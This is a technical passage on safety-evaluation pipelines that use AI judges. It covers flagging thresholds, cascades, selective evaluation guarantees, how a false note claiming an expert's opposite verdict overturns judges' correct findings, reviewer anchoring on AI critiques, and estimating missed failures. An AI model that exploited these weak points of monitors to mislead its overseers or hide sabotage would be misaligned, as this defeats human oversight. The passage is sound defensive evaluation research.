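| Loose | $43,000 | $10,000 | $53,000 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest of the three. Reading nothing would cost $200,000, and so would reading everything.

When evaluators consider lowering a threshold, they should look at the failure rate among the outputs this would add, not at the precision of the whole queue. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 1,490 outputs, of which only 20, or 1.3%, are failures. That is below the 2% cut-off. The failure rate across the whole loose queue is 9%, but most of those failures would be in the queue at the middle threshold anyway.

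The answer can change with different scores. In the score table, 3% of the outputs that scored 4 were failures. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 in that pipeline would reduce the total cost from $43,200 to $35,200.

Evaluators rarely know what a miss costs, but they may not need a precise figure. Among these three thresholds, the middle one is cheapest if a miss costs between about $177 and $1,490. Above $1,490, the loose threshold is cheapest, because its extra reviews cost about $1,490 for each additional failure they catch. A team that insists on the loose threshold is therefore acting as though a miss costs at least $1,490, and it can consider whether that figure is realistic.

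Reviewers sometimes overlook failures, which makes each review worth less and raises the cut-off. If they catch 90% of failures, the cut-off rises from 2% to 2.2%, and the loose threshold is then cheapest only when each miss costs more than about $1,660. Reviewers also fail some clean outputs by mistake. If they do this to 3% of clean outputs and each mistake costs $200, the cut-off rises to about 2.9%.

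A pipeline that looks for several faults also needs several thresholds, because some faults cost more to miss than others. If a miss costs $10,000, perfect reviewers should read every output with more than a 0.2% chance of failure, but if it costs $100, they should read only those with more than a 20% chance.

### A guaranteed level of agreement

The fourth rule controls the quality of the verdicts that nobody checks. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) calls this *selective evaluation*. A judge predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The evaluator accepts the verdict if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise the judge abstains.

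The evaluator chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators on the accepted verdicts, and an *error level*, such as 0.1. The error level is the largest acceptable chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that misses the target.

The method first needs a measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues found that both the probability a judge assigned to its own answer and the confidence it stated when asked were far too high. They replaced both with *simulated annotators*. For each of five people, they showed the judge five examples of that person's preferences and asked it to predict the person's choice on the new item. They then averaged the predicted probabilities. The confidence is the average for the more popular answer, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

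On AlpacaEval, a set of chat responses, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Most of the improvement may have come from averaging over varied prompts, since the error still fell to 0.113 when the researchers gave the examples random labels.

The evaluator then tests a threshold on the calibration set. Suppose 100 calibration items have a confidence of at least 0.95, and the judge disagrees with people on 5 of them. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 5 or fewer disagreements would be 5.8%. This is below the test's error level of 10%, so the threshold passes. With 6 disagreements, the chance would be 11.7%, and the threshold would fail.

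The same test can be written as an upper bound on the disagreement rate, which is the highest true rate at which a result this good would still occur at least 10% of the time. The bound is about 9.1% for 5 disagreements and 10.3% for 6, so an observed agreement of 94% isn't enough to establish a true rate of at least 90%. More data narrows this margin, and with 400 accepted items, an observed disagreement rate of nearly 8% could pass.

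Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this by testing from the strictest threshold down and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can end on a threshold that is too loose only if it wrongly passed the first such threshold it reached, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If the strictest threshold accepts fewer than 22 items, it will fail even with no disagreements, so the evaluator has to start with a looser one.

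The last part is a *cascade* of judges. A cheap judge sees every item, and the items on which it abstains go to successively stronger judges. The evaluator calibrates each judge only on the items on which all earlier judges abstained. With three judges, each gets a third of the error level, which keeps the chance that any of them misses the target within 0.1. Each test is therefore harder to pass, and a judge can now have at most 4 disagreements in 100.

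Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. They set a target of 90% agreement and ran the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration items. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of the runs and accepted verdicts on 55.7% of the items.

They also tried the simpler approach of using GPT-4 with the loosest threshold whose observed disagreement was below 10%. Coverage was similar, at 57.7%, but only 47.5% of the runs met the target. A threshold chosen because it only just passes on one sample will miss the target about half the time on new items.

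The models are now far out of date, so these results are of historical interest, but the statistical procedure works with any judge. On a set of real chatbot conversations, using five simulated annotators instead of one more than quadrupled the cost but raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%.

### What the agreement guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds if the calibration items are independent random draws from the same population as the items the judge will see later. Jung and colleagues departed from this condition by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. More than 90% of runs still met the target, with somewhat lower coverage. But both sets came from the same source of conversations, so this was a milder change than moving to a new task.

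The guarantee also holds only on average over the accepted verdicts, so a judge can meet a 90% target while being wrong about most outputs of one uncommon kind. And because the guarantee covers agreement with the annotators' majority label, it doesn't protect against mistakes the judge shares with them.

Annotators also tended to disagree more on the items where the judge abstained. On average, 82% of them chose the majority answer on those items, compared with 90% on the items the judge decided. If a single reviewer handles the escalated items, another reviewer would often have decided them differently.

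Selective evaluation also sends people different outputs than a flagging threshold would. It accepts a confident verdict of "failure", so nobody reads that output, whereas a flagging pipeline would put it at the top of the queue.

Overall agreement is the wrong thing to guarantee when failures are rare. In the example pipeline, a judge that never flagged anything would meet the 90% agreement target with full coverage but miss all 200 failures.

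Evaluators can apply the same bound to a more useful quantity, such as the share of unflagged outputs that are failures. To show with 90% confidence that this share is below 0.5%, they would need a random sample of 460 unflagged outputs with no failures. At the middle threshold, where the true share is 0.32%, a sample of that size would contain no failures only about 23% of the time. A larger sample could include a few failures and still show that the share is below 0.5%.

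### Confidence in a newer judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. The researchers accepted JEV's high-confidence verdicts and sent the remaining cases to GPT-6 Astra, which judged them without seeing JEV's output. In these tests, JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra.

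All four researchers are at Carnegie Mellon University. They acknowledge funding from the American standards agency NIST and a university centre, and free use of models from OpenAI, which makes GPT-6. They mention no support from TypeSafe.

In a test on 1,610 pairs of answers, a cascade accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and sent the other 31.5% to GPT-6. The cascade was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6, the stronger judge, because the two judges made different mistakes and most of JEV's were on pairs that were escalated. However, 83% of the pairs came from an easier benchmark. On the harder one, JudgeBench, the cascade escalated 65% of the pairs, cost only a third less than GPT-6 alone and scored slightly lower, though the difference could be chance.

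Li and colleagues chose thresholds by comparing the cascade with GPT-6 on labelled items. Each item counts as +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. They were willing to lose two percentage points of accuracy, and their cautious rule takes the loosest threshold for which

mean difference − 1.645 × (standard deviation / √n) ≥ −0.02

The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound on the difference. In 40% to 50% of simulated draws, a rule that used only the mean chose thresholds that lost more than two points, regardless of the number of labels. The cautious rule, which uses the lower bound, did so in about 5% of draws with roughly 100 labels, and in under 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold. The shortcut in the TL;DR experiment also failed about half the time.

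The researchers then fixed the procedure in advance and ran it on two new sets of questions that JEV found difficult. Using 100 labels from each set, the cautious rule set strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while JEV alone was 76.1% accurate. Because JEV was weak on these questions, the cascade had to escalate 74% of the pairs to keep that accuracy, so it saved only a quarter of the fee.

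No confidence threshold helped when JEV checked general responses for invented claims without a reference text. On 200 such responses, it agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence predicted its own errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). Escalating to GPT-5.4 wouldn't have fixed this, because that model agreed with only 56% of the labels and was even more confident.

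Wrong labels may explain part of that result. In another part of the same benchmark, a human check of 26 answers that JEV and GPT-6 had both apparently got wrong showed that the evidence did not support 24 of the labels. But in many safety reviews, a judge must assess long free text with no reference, so evaluators should test a judge's confidence on their own material before relying on it.

Writing style also misled JEV. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% of pairs in which the worse answer was. A confidence threshold only catches mistakes the judge is unsure about, so it can miss errors caused by a polished wrong answer.

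These tests measure whether a judge can pick the better of two answers or spot a wrong one, on benchmarks where wrong answers are common. The thresholds therefore don't carry over to a search for rare failures. Li and colleagues also leave for future work thresholds based on the costs of errors and escalation.

### Ranking outputs by what a review can change

Under the cost rule, evaluators review an output when *p* × *s* × *M* is greater than *R*. If they don't have time to review every output that qualifies, they can rank those outputs by *psM*/*R*, the expected benefit per dollar of review, and start with the highest.

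Ranking outputs by the expected value of reviewing them can give a different order from ranking them by the judge's estimated probability of failure. Suppose one output has a 40% chance of being a failure, but is so ambiguous that a reviewer would recognise the failure only 30% of the time. Another has a 20% chance, but a reviewer could almost always tell by checking one number. If each missed failure costs $1,000, reviewing the first output is worth $120 and reviewing the second is worth about $200.

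*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related ranking. It multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and by how much the error matters, then divides by the cost of the review. The benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half are correct, and half contain planted errors of five types, such as a changed number or an exaggerated scope.

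Reviewers had time to check 144 answers, 20% of the total, and 360 answers were wrong, so at least 60.0% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of them unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. But the review-value ranking selected about 102 errors that could be corrected mechanically from the source, compared with about 43 for the risk ranking. After review, 71.6% of the wrong answers were still uncorrected with the review-value ranking, and 88.1% with the risk ranking.

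The improvement left more of the serious errors unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the share left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%. In one run that they broke down by error type, the review-value queue included nearly all the changed numbers and none of the 60 answers with exaggerated scope, which they had rated twice as severe but hard to correct.

Safety evaluators would usually want the opposite, because they review outputs to find out whether a model is dangerous, and a confirmed failure can delay a release even if nobody can repair the output. Park and colleagues give no credit for withholding an answer or passing it to someone else. Safety evaluators should therefore replace ease of correction with the chance that a review would change the decision at stake. A first example of sabotage could affect that decision far more than a fortieth example of a known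 minor fault, which may not affect it at all.

The figures are weak evidence about real review queues. The researchers all work at one company, Tynapse. They planted the errors, set the ratings for severity and ease of correction by hand, and made the corrections with fixed rules instead of people. Raising the two ratings behind ease of correction by 0.2 for every error type was enough to make the review-value ranking slightly worse than the risk ranking.

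### Whether a second judge should see the first verdict

A cascade saves reviewers' time only if the second judge can correct the first one's mistakes. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 that JEV got wrong. Both judges got the other 15 wrong, so escalating those pairs to GPT-6 would not have helped.

Shared errors can be much more common than this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch, 2026), a separate study cited by Li and colleagues, compared JEV with three low-priced language models at checking answers against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, and a cascade that started with JEV was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

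Showing the second judge the first one's verdict adds another way for errors to spread. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this kind of influence on judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first assessed an AI agent's work normally, then assessed it again with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

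A false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and overturned some for all four judges on all five datasets. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then failed the agent and wrote that it was deferring to the expert. In 67% and 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude models tested, the judge likewise found the right answer and then abandoned it. Asking such a judge to investigate more thoroughly would not help much, since these two models changed their verdicts more often in the runs where they investigated longest.

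In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Brown and colleagues varied the supposed source of the note and counted how many extra faults the judge reported. The effect was largest when the supposed source was a domain expert and smallest, though still substantial, when it was an earlier language-model judge. Notes claiming failure also overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success on four of the five datasets. This is a problem for a flagging pipeline, because every output that reaches the second judge is already suspected of failure.

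Suppose a second judge assesses the example pipeline's 660 flagged outputs without seeing the first verdict. If it recognises 136 of the 170 failures (80%) and clears 441 of the 490 false alarms (90%), it reports 185 failures, of which 136 are real and 49 are false alarms.

Now suppose the second judge is told that each output has been flagged, and the note affects it as much as the expert's note affected Sonnet 4.6. In that experiment, 18% of correct verdicts became wrong and 30% of wrong verdicts became right. The second judge would wrongly fail about 79 more clean outputs and catch about 10 more failures. It would report about 275 failures, although the whole pipeline contains only 200. A note from another judge would probably do less damage, but most of the verdicts it changed would still go from right to wrong.

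The 10 extra failures are a reason not to dismiss the first verdict altogether. Brown and colleagues found that about a third of the helpful changes came from the note prompting the judge to run a check it had skipped. They argue that judges should learn to use earlier verdicts only when the evidence supports them.

When the researchers warned the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion, harmful changes fell from 18% to 5%, but helpful ones also fell, from 30% to 12%. A warning may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote this one knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

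Telling the judge in a note that a fault was present influenced it far more than asking it to check for the fault. Evaluators can therefore tell the second judge which messages the first judge cited, so it can check them, but withhold the first judge's score and conclusion. They can also have the second judge record a verdict before and after seeing the first judge's verdict, to find out whether seeing it changed the result.

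Even a fully independent second judge may not replace human review. In the example, it clears 475 of the flagged outputs, but 34 of those (7%) are failures. When a review costs $20 and a missed failure costs $1,000, review is worthwhile above a 2% failure rate, so people should still read the cleared outputs. The second judge would have to recognise about 95% of the flagged failures before people could safely skip the outputs it cleared at those prices.

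## Whether reviewers should see the automated critique

A judge's critique can point a reviewer to a fault they would have missed. It also reveals the judge's verdict, and reviewers who know the verdict tend to move towards it. Their labels are then no longer an independent check on the judge.

Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of failures and wrongly fail 3% of clean outputs when they don't see the critiques. Of the example pipeline's 660 flagged outputs, they would fail about 153 of the 170 real failures and 15 of the 490 clean outputs. Now suppose that seeing the critiques raises those rates to 95% and 15%. The reviewers would catch eight or nine more failures, but they would also wrongly fail about 59 more clean outputs. The judge's precision would appear to be 36%, when it is really 26%. These rates are hypothetical, but experiments give some idea of how large the two effects are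 in practice.

### How critiques help

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to find faults in summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. People then listed every fault they could find in summaries written by the model, honest summaries written by people, and summaries people had written with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. For each summary, one labeller worked alone and another saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness. The assisted labeller could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

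Assisted labellers found about 50% more faults. In the misleading summaries, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of assisted labellers' critiques valid and 73% of unassisted labellers', so assistance barely changed the proportion of invalid critiques.

Assisted labellers wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every misleading summary contained a flaw, so this check couldn't show how often a critique persuades someone to fail a clean output, which is the main danger when three in four flags are false alarms. Assisted labellers found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and nobody established which figure was closer to the truth. Assisted labellers also edited only 15.3% of the critiques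 they adopted. The models are long out of date.

A more recent experiment at Google DeepMind tested the parts of a critique separately. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence level. They showed different groups of crowd workers different parts of its output for the 280 sentences from Gemini's answers on which the fact-checker was least confident. Workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the search results and selected quotations. No other form of help improved accuracy significantly.

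The fuller versions failed because their benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. When the fact-checker was right, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time, compared with 71% for those without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than those without help. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the fact-checker was right, which was better than workers without help, and 64% of the time when it was wrong, which was no worse.

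In a later round, the same pool of workers had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them the full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. A critique that helps new reviewers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

Showing people arguments for both sides has had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The single copy argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the example pipeline, critiques that argue for "failure" are wrong more often,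 74% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that reading GPT-4's arguments for both answers helped people when the model's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing workers two opposing fact-checks neither helped nor misled them.

### Anchoring and automation bias

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees, even if it is uninformative. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They estimated 25% after the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65.

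*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Hiding that a suggestion came from a model might reduce this bias, but it wouldn't prevent anchoring.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* compared crowd workers who saw GPT-4's labels with a blind control group. Five workers chose theme labels for each excerpt from community conversations. In the blind group, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. In the groups that saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. One of these groups knew that the suggestions came from AI and another did not, so disclosure seems to have made little difference. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time.

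The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from workers who had not seen its suggestions (the blind group) and 0.79 against labels from workers who had. Agreement among the workers rose too. All five chose GPT-4's label 8% of the time in the blind group and 38% of the time when the interface had highlighted it in advance.

Some of this change may have improved the labels, because GPT-4 could have noticed themes the workers missed. The task was subjective and had no answer key, so the experiment can't separate help from undue influence. Either way, the assisted labels are no use for checking GPT-4, and a critic trained on such labels would learn to repeat GPT-4's mistakes.

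A much smaller study suggests the same thing. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but anchoring would narrow the range in this way.

### Bias in the Loop

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on people who check suggested answers. Each of 2,784 American crowd workers looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", appeared above each table, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written the suggestions so they could control the errors, and experts had already established the right answers.

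The researchers varied three conditions at random, which made eight groups:

- **Effort:** Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to reject it.
- **Early accuracy:** The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the others.
- **Pay:** Half of the workers could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

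Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of these had a wrong suggestion and three had a correct one. *Undercorrection* is the share of wrong suggestions that a worker accepts, and *overcorrection* is the share of correct suggestions that a worker rejects.

Workers made the right decision about two-thirds of the time. They rejected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the task's definitions, so undercorrection ranged from 18% to 69%. If the four wrong suggestions included one of each type, undercorrection averaged about a third, and the overall accuracy implies that overcorrection did too. Much of the overcorrection came from one table, where only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure that depended on a technical distinction.

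Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell. Beck and colleagues present this as a drawback of the extra work, but accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics. Safety reviewers could also become more willing to accept a judge's critiques, right or wrong, if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written reason. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another group correct it.

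Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference. But Beck and colleagues note that AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people, which is a reason for evaluation teams not to rely only on their own staff to check their judges.

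The accuracy of the first three suggestions did not meaningfully affect how workers treated the next seven, although the researchers had predicted it would. The workers may have assessed each table independently, or they may have started with beliefs that three examples couldn't change. The bonus had no clear effect either.

The study's main weakness is that every worker saw suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused. Perhaps workers accepted most of the figures that broke the definitions because the definitions were hard, and would have made the same mistakes without help.

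### From emissions tables to model outputs

Checking a digit against a table is much easier than deciding whether a model's help with a trip to Nevada was sycophantic. A safety review is more like the cases workers handled worst, where they had to apply a definition. A critique also includes reasons, while the emissions task provided only a number. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Both differences suggest that a critique would influence safety reviewers more than the number influenced workers in the emissions task.

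Other differences suggest the opposite. Safety reviewers may have more expertise than crowd workers, and a critique that cites numbered messages is easier to check than an unsupported claim. Reviewers who spend 55 hours on a queue in which most flags are wrong may start to dismiss flags too readily. An experiment with ten tables can't show whether that happens, and its result on early accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of hundreds of false alarms.

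The harm also depends on which outputs people are reviewing. Reviewers who agree with the judge too readily will confirm false alarms among flagged outputs and overlook the judge's misses among unflagged ones. Overlooking even one miss can have a large effect. In the earlier sample of 300 unflagged outputs with one miss, a reviewer who accepts the verdict "clean" for that output raises the judge's measured sensitivity from 85% to 100%.

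### Four ways to arrange the review

| Workflow | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Blind label first, critique second | Two decisions on every output | First label: checking the judge and estimating rates. Second label: deciding single cases |
| Critique or evidence without the score | Reviewers may overlook what the judge overlooked | Deciding single cases, especially in long transcripts |
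| Suggested label that the reviewer must reselect | Labels probably still lean towards the judge | Deciding low-stakes single cases |
| People write the criteria and a model matches them | Expert time to write criteria, plus a blind check of the matches | Deciding many similar cases |

Reviewers can record a blind label before they see the critique. *Tampered ML* (2026) did this to check flaws that researchers had planted in the designs of machine-learning experiments. Reviewers saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one, or "Unclear". The interface then revealed the flaw, and they rated it valid, ambiguous or invalid. The first answer shows whether people notice the flaw unaided, and the second shows whether they accept it once it is revealed. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI system's advice if they had to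 make a decision before seeing it.

Evaluators need to keep the labels reviewers give both before and after reading the automated critique. Reviewers who already agree with the judge have little reason to change their labels, so nearly all the revisions will be towards the judge's verdict. If evaluators overwrite the first label with the second, the judge's measured accuracy will rise even when many of the revisions are mistakes. When a critique seems to have revealed a real oversight, another reviewer who hasn't seen the critique can decide the case.

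Hiding the judge's score from reviewers isn't enough, because the critique usually reveals the verdict. If the judge writes that the target encouraged the Nevada trip despite warning signs, the reviewer can guess that the score was high. Jain and colleagues' results favour showing quotations without the judge's reasoning or verdict. This is easy with Petri, whose judge already extracts quotations. Evaluators should show quotations for unflagged outputs too, or their presence will reveal which outputs were flagged. But if the judge quoted the wrong passages, reviewers may not look any further, so their labels are a poor test of what the judge misses.

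*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing applications such as a human resources chatbot. Reviewers see a model's suggested label and highlighted claims. To reduce automation bias, the tool requires them to choose a label from the full list instead of just approving the suggestion.

Tan and colleagues didn't test whether this works, and there is reason to doubt it. Some workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* saw suggestions only as text and had to select every label themselves, yet they still adopted most of the suggestions. The problem matters more in Kaleidoscope because reviewers' labels determine which judges' scores count. A judge's scores count only if its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for each label, is above 0.5. The rise in GPT-4's score from 0.47 to 0.79 would have crossed that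 threshold, although that study averaged F1 differently. Kaleidoscope's pilot, with eight testers and about 40 human-reviewed outputs, assessed usability, not whether the evaluations were correct.

**People write the criteria and a model matches them.** In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) objects to the two usual arrangements. When reviewers are asked to approve a model's proposals under time pressure, they believe the model instead of checking it (the *rubber-stamp effect*). Blind labelling avoids this but gives people no support in a tiring task that they perform inconsistently.

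In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads outputs from anonymised systems in random order and highlights or notes the information that matters. A model turns each note into a "nugget", a question about one piece of information. For instance, a note about crime and Mexico's avocado industry becomes a question about how demand for avocados contributed to crime. The expert can edit the question, and then marks the information as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model then checks every output against every nugget and quotes the passages that match.

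For sycophancy, a nugget to avoid might be helping with a risky plan after the user mentions not having slept. A reviewer could check whether an output matches that nugget much faster than they could check an overall score. But the model can still match nuggets wrongly, so evaluators need blind labels on a sample of its decisions, including outputs where it found no match. The tool also shows experts which passages a nugget matches, which helps them find and reword bad nuggets. A final test then needs new outputs. Dietz reports no experiment with users, so nobody has shown that this approach produces better labels than blind review.

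### Measuring the pull

Evaluators can measure how much the critique influences their own reviewers by randomly assigning some outputs to blind review and others to review with the critique. Suppose they split the example pipeline's 660 flagged outputs in half and mix in unflagged outputs so that blind reviewers can't tell which were flagged. At the hypothetical rates from the start of this section, blind reviewers would confirm about 84 of their 330 flagged outputs as failures (25%), and those who saw the critique would confirm about 118 of theirs (36%).

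This shows that the critiques changed the labels, but not whether the labels got better or worse. To find out, several other reviewers need to settle the right answers without knowing the judge's verdict or which group an output came from. The evaluators can then separate the two effects:

| | Blind review | With critique | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms accepted, out of 245 | 7 (3%) | 37 (15%) | 12 points (7 to 17) |
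| Failures confirmed, out of 85 | 77 (90%) | 81 (95%) | 5 points (−3 to 13) |

The harm is clear here, but there could be no benefit. The evaluators would need roughly 430 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 95%.

If every reviewer labels some outputs with the critique and some without it, differences in attitude between reviewers largely cancel out. However, reading critiques may teach reviewers what to look for, which would affect their later blind labels. Doing the blind items first avoids this. Using separate groups also avoids it, but with only two or three people in each, one enthusiast or sceptic could account for the whole difference between the groups.

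The check also needs repeating, because the effect of assistance can change as reviewers gain experience. One option is to have reviewers judge 10% of the flagged outputs in every batch without seeing the critique. In the example, that would provide about 49 false alarms per batch, so matching the 245 in the table would take five batches.

Random assignment works poorly for studying the judge's misses because they are rare. Evaluators can instead plant errors by attaching a false "clean" verdict to known failures and mixing them into the queue. They can also attach false critiques to clean outputs. Blind reviewers must see the same outputs, or errors caused by a difficult case will be mistaken for the judge's influence. Suppose each group gets 60 known failures. If the blind reviewers overlook 6 and those who see the false verdict overlook 15, the verdict raises the miss rate by an estimated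 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 28.

The planted errors should resemble the judge's real mistakes. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most wrong digits but few errors of definition, so a test with only obvious mistakes would make reviewers look more independent than they are. The evaluators must also remove the planted verdicts from the data before calculating results.

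## Estimating the true failure rate from judge scores and human checks

Evaluators can use blind labels to estimate how often the model really fails. Counting only the confirmed flags misses failures that the judge didn't flag. Even with perfectly accurate reviewers, this count puts the example pipeline's failure rate at 1.7% instead of 2%, and their labels wouldn't reveal the gap.

### Verification bias

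Labeling only flagged outputs also makes the judge's sensitivity appear to be 100% instead of 85%, because its misses are never counted. Its specificity appears to be 0%, because the judge flagged all 490 clean outputs that the reviewers read.

This is *verification bias*, which arises when a test's result determines which cases get a proper check. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it for medical tests in 1983, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes that the same problem arises when a model's confidence determines which of its answers people check.

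Going by the labels alone, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all 9,340 unflagged outputs are clean, to 95.1%, if all of them are failures. Reviewing the flagged outputs more carefully would not narrow this range. The higher figure seems implausible only if we already trust the judge, which is what the evaluators are trying to check. They need to review a random sample of the unflagged outputs so that they can calculate how far off their estimate might be.

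### Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs

Suppose reviewers read 500 of the 9,340 unflagged outputs, which takes about 42 hours. The unflagged outputs include 30 failures, so the reviewers would find 1.6 on average, and about one time in five they would find none.

Finding no failures in a random sample of 500 unflagged outputs doesn't rule out misses. If a share *p* of the unflagged outputs are failures, the chance that all 500 are clean is (1 − *p*)^500. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so the 95% upper bound on misses is 0.6% of the 9,340 unflagged outputs, or about 56. The judge's sensitivity could then be as low as 170/226, or 75%.

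The same reasoning gives a shortcut called the *rule of three*. After *n* random checks with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or nine misses in this pipeline, reviewers would have to read 3,000 unflagged outputs without finding a failure.

### Correcting the flag rate

Another approach is to start with the judge's flag rate and correct it for the judge's known errors. Flags come from failures that the judge catches and clean outputs that it flags by mistake. If *r* is the true failure rate,

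flag rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for *r* gives

r = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016/0.80 = 2.0%, which is the true failure rate.

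The evaluators have to know the judge's error rates, though, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on specificity. With the same flag rate, assuming a specificity of 96% would give an estimated failure rate of 3.2%, assuming 94% would give 0.8%, and assuming 93% would give a negative estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. Assuming 80% or 90% instead of 85% would change the estimate only to 2.1% or 1.9%.

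*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of

[f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *f* is the flag rate, *n* is the number of outputs the judge scored, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled clean outputs. The paper's formula treats "correct" as the positive class, so its "sensitivity" is our specificity and its "specificity" is our sensitivity. An evaluator who enters the share of outputs that passed but forgets to swap sensitivity and specificity would get an accuracy of 110% for the example.

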